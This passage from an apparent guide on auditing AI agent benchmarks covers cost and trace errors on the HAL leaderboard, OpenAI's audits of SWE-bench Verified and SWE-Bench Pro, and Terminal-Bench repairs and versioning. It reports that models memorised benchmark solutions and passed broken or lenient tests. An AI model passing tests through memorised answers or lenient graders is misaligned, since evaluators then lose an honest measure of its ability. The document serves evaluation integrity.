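- HAL's cost column counted some model calls twice. Its logging software recorded both a wrapper call and the call inside it, and the program added up both. Costs were exactly doubled in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Because the error affected only some runs, it also changed which agents looked like good value.
- HAL's traces contained actions by the grader. To find the correct final state, τ-bench's grader replays the reference solution through the same software that records the agent's actions. Its steps appeared as the agent's in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool call at all, but the trace showed the complete reference solution.
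- Regrading old τ²-bench files with newer software changed the scores, sometimes wrongly. In four telecom files, the program did not recognise the agent's name and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program still printed a result.

Correct repairs to τ²-bench also changed scores. An announced fix to its banking grader moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed 77 of 800 verdicts in four older files, some to pass and others to fail, and reversed the order of two models. The release notes listed the airline changes but included no warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable.

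Liu reported the HAL faults on September 3, 2026. By October 7, the maintainers had reproduced all three on their own records and added notices to the leaderboard. In the notices, they describe the Generalist's scores as lower bounds and tell users to remove the reference actions from traces. But the stored records and published numbers have not changed, so anyone who downloaded them earlier may never see the notices. The maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied by November 3.

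The audit itself needed a correction. Liu first identified graded trials by looking for the reference actions at the end of each record, which missed 73 Generalist trials where those actions appeared in the middle. The scripts and the correction are public, so readers can check both versions. Auditors should publish at least their scripts and any corrections.

Liu proposes four checks that leaderboards could run with little extra code:

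- Report the share of trials that the grader scored. A score of 30% with 51% graded means that the full result could lie anywhere from 30% to 79%.
- Count the cost of each model call once, and publish the ratio between the total over all log entries and the total over top-level entries. A ratio of exactly 2 suggests double counting.
- Label every recorded action with its source: the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
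- Name the version of the grader and the task data behind each score, and publish every verdict that changes in a regrade.

Liu also recommends putting a list of known errors in the downloadable archive, so that anyone who downloads the data also gets the list. An outsider can request the first figure before doing any regrading. If it is well below 100%, comparing agents has to wait until someone grades the rest.

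### Reviewing failed tasks: SWE-bench Verified

Someone has to compare the instruction with the grader and read failed attempts to find out whether a task is impossible or its tests reject good work, because regrading can't show either. OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks show that such a review can find many faults and still easily miss others.

SWE-bench gives the agent a problem report and grades the repair with the project's own tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

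By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. The audit covered the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

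The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, a fix could pass the tests only if it was written in a particular way. One set of tests, for example, imported a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the problem report, so a correct fix with another function name failed. In 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't part of the task description. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs. The other 5.1% had various problems.

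The audit's 59.4% rate probably overstates the share of broken tasks in the whole benchmark, because tasks that a model fails are more likely to be broken. The rate represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no agent could honestly pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. The audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, so it provides little evidence about tests that accept bad repairs.

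OpenAI also found that models had learned some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the software version that had introduced that parameter.

To test more broadly for prior exposure to the tasks, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, original repair and tests, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the three models revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced original repairs or exact details of some tasks. One recalled a task's description and repair from its identification number. These results show that the models had been exposed to some tasks,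 but OpenAI did not estimate how many points that exposure added to any score.

The two problems reinforce each other. If a test requires a function name that the instruction doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the original repair can pass where a model that reasons well from the instruction fails. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built from longer software changes.

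### How the replacement failed

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates that audit to July 2026.

An automatic filter read the tasks' instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one, AI agents repeatedly explored each task's code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own opinion from the instruction, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis.

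The review with agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). When the agents named a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The agents and engineers differed most on tests that accept incomplete work. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1%. The engineers were also more likely to give one task several labels.

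This disagreement doesn't show which group was right. Engineers may notice missing tests that agents overlook. They may also call a requirement hidden when it is clear from the surrounding code, which the agents could explore. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

A model can pass some broken tasks. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If the engineers' count of 249 is right, it passed at least 105. Lenient tests, memorized fixes and lucky guesses could all produce such passes. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

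The estimate also depends on the filter, because reviewers did not examine the other 445 tasks in depth. The filter may have missed some faults, especially in tasks that models pass without obvious trouble. If reviewers had checked a random 30 of the 445 and found no faults, they could have said with 95% confidence that at most about 42 of the 445 were faulty. An auditor who reviews only suspicious tasks should report the number of faults found, not a fault rate for the benchmark.

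Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its conclusion but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't check the judgments or calculate scores on the sound tasks. This matters more because OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited. Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the audit's results, any hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark.

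### Correcting a benchmark: Terminal-Bench 2.1

OpenAI replaced one faulty benchmark with another that also had faults, which it had not yet found. A faulty benchmark can be corrected instead, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the best-documented case. Although the previous version had gone through human review, checks by language models and attempts to exploit its graders, users filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks within months of its release.

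Buchanan and colleagues revised 28 of the 89 tasks. (Harbor's dataset page lists 26, which shows why a release needs one authoritative list of changes.) In 16 tasks, the instruction didn't match the tests. Twelve had broken because software or websites had changed since release, and eight had unsuitable environments or too few resources. Some tasks had more than one fault.

One AI agent collected the evidence on each task, a second classified the fault and proposed a repair, and a third challenged the proposal and ran the reference solution. People decided which repairs to accept. The agents flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the final list, which gives a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. These figures may be too favourable, because the agents' findings helped to create the list. Low-cost models often disagreed about whether an outside change had broken a task, so the maintainers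 relied on rerunning the reference solution to find out.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. The average pass rates on some of the revised tasks show what the repairs did:

| Task | Before | After | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% | Tests |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% | Instruction, environment, tests and resources |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% | Instruction and tests |
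| rstan-to-pystan | 58.3% | 58.3% | Reference solution |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% | Reference solution |

The pass rate on overfull-hbox fell because the old grader had accepted wrong outputs. A broken build had left it with nothing to compare them against. The changes add about four points to a typical agent's score, averaged over all 89 tasks.

The order of the agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958), but individual scores moved by up to 12 points and positions by up to three places. The old version was therefore good enough to show roughly which agents were strongest, but not to choose between agents ranked next to each other. The repairs helped strong agents more, because 19 of the 28 tasks were hard ones that weak agents seldom solve in any version. The two weakest agents lost accuracy.

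A repair can make a task easier than intended. The AI company Z.ai had already corrected 11 of these tasks in its own version of the benchmark. When an instruction and a test conflicted, Z.ai usually added the test's requirement to the instruction, which gives the agent part of the solution. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution.

Z.ai also adapted some tasks to a particular agent harness, for example by telling agents not to open images with a certain tool. Buchanan and colleagues avoided such changes so that every agent faces the same task. They also advise maintainers to document any change in difficulty and not to adjust a repaired task to bring back its old pass rate, because that would restore the effect of the fault.

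### Version numbers and old results

A corrected benchmark is useful only if readers can tell which version produced a score. The Terminal-Bench team now uses three-part version numbers that indicate what to do with old trials. Terminal-Bench defines them as follows:

| Number that rises | What changed | Old trials |
|---|---|---|
| First (1.0.0 to 2.0.0) | Instructions, tools, data, agent resources or the set of tasks | Run again |
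| Second (1.0.0 to 1.1.0) | The grader | Regrade |
| Third (1.0.0 to 1.0.1) | Documentation, or an unreliable reference solution | Reuse |

Version 2.1 came before this rule. It changed instructions and resources, so today it would be 3.0.

Each task has its own version number, and the benchmark's version number reflects the largest change among its tasks. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that trials of unchanged tasks can be left as they are. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *every benchmark is broken*, had called for small corrective releases like these.

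Suppose the office builders clarify two instructions and correct six graders. With five trials per task, each agent has to repeat 10 trials, and the builders regrade 30 more and keep the results of the remaining 560. HAL's runs cost $1.84 per trial on average. At that rate, the new trials cost about $18 per agent, compared with $1,104 for a complete rerun.

Regrading works only if the builders saved what the new grader needs. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has saved the files it passes to its separate grading container, so a later grader can use them.

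Liu's findings suggest three precautions. Builders should first run the old grader on the saved files and confirm that it reproduces the old verdicts. If it doesn't, the files are incomplete or the software is misreading them. The program should stop, rather than just print warnings, when many replayed tool calls return different results from the original trial. People should also read a sample of the changed verdicts, since a repaired grader can contain new mistakes.

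Reusing old trials is risky if the software or the model may have changed since they ran. Terminal-Bench counts pinning a package's version as a third-number change, but reusing trials after that change is safe only if the package stayed the same between the old trials and the pinning. A score that combines old and new trials may also combine two versions of a model, if the provider updated it in between. The office builders therefore publish the date of every trial. If a provider has withdrawn a model, they leave its old score in the table for the old benchmark version and compare the model with newer agents only on unchanged tasks.

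Every corrected release should come with the reason for each change and the scores before and after it. Suppose version 1.1.0 of the office benchmark changes six graders to accept calendar invitations, which the instructions had always allowed:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in version 1.0.0 | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Regraded trials | 30 | 30 |
| Fail to pass | 2 | 18 |
| Pass to fail | 0 | 0 |
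| Score in version 1.1.0 | 65.3% | 63.0% |

The gap falls from 5 points to 2.3 because agent B tends to use invitations while agent A tends to use emails. The company at the start of this section now has a much weaker reason to pay more for agent A. If the builders had published only the new scores, readers might have thought that agent B had improved.

### When to retire a benchmark

The best argument for correcting a benchmark rather than replacing it is that a new one brings new faults. A maintained benchmark improves as users report problems, and its old results remain partly usable. Terminal-Bench criticizes the usual pattern, in which a benchmark's faults go unfixed until agents have solved its valid tasks and everyone abandons it.

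Maintainers can rewrite a test that demands a hidden function name, but they can't remove a published solution from a model that has learned it. They can replace the leaked tasks, but if most tasks have leaked, the result is effectively a new benchmark. OpenAI's case for dropping SWE-bench Verified therefore rests more on contamination than on the faulty tests.

Correcting a benchmark also doesn't keep it difficult. The top scores on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro V2 are about 99%. A benchmark with scores this high can hardly rank the best models, but it can still show that a cheaper model is good enough.

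Maintainers can postpone retirement by replacing individual tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two that agents always solved, two that models refused, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. A task counts as always solved only if every size of model in the latest generation of every family passes it in all five attempts. Removing always-solved tasks would not suit the office benchmark, because it is meant to cover routine work.

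The office builders decided in advance when they would retire the benchmark. They will retire it if comparisons with new private tasks show that public scores have become inflated for most leading agents, if assistants no longer do the work it covers, or if nobody has time to investigate reported faults. If many tasks are broken, they will repair them as long as the faults are identifiable and the repaired tasks pass the release tests again. Until then, they will publish scores on the unaffected tasks, with wider intervals.

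To retire the benchmark, its maintainers will close the leaderboard to new entries, state the reason and date on the page and inside the downloadable archive, and publish their verdict on every task. They will also keep the traces, graders and final states available so that readers can check the old scores, which papers and sales material will continue to quote.
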